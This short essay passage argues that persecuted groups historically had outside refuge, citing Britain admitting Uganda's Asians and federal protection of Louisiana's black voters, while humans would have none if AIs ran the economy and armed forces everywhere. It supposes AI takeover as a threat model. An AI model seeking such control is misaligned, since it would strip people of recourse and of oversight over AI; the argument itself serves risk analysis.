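The victims often also had outsiders to turn to. Britain admitted more than 27,000 of Uganda's Asians, and the federal government eventually returned to protect black voters in Louisiana. If AIs ran the economy and the armed forces everywhere, humans would have no other country to go to, and any outside help would have to come from other AIs.
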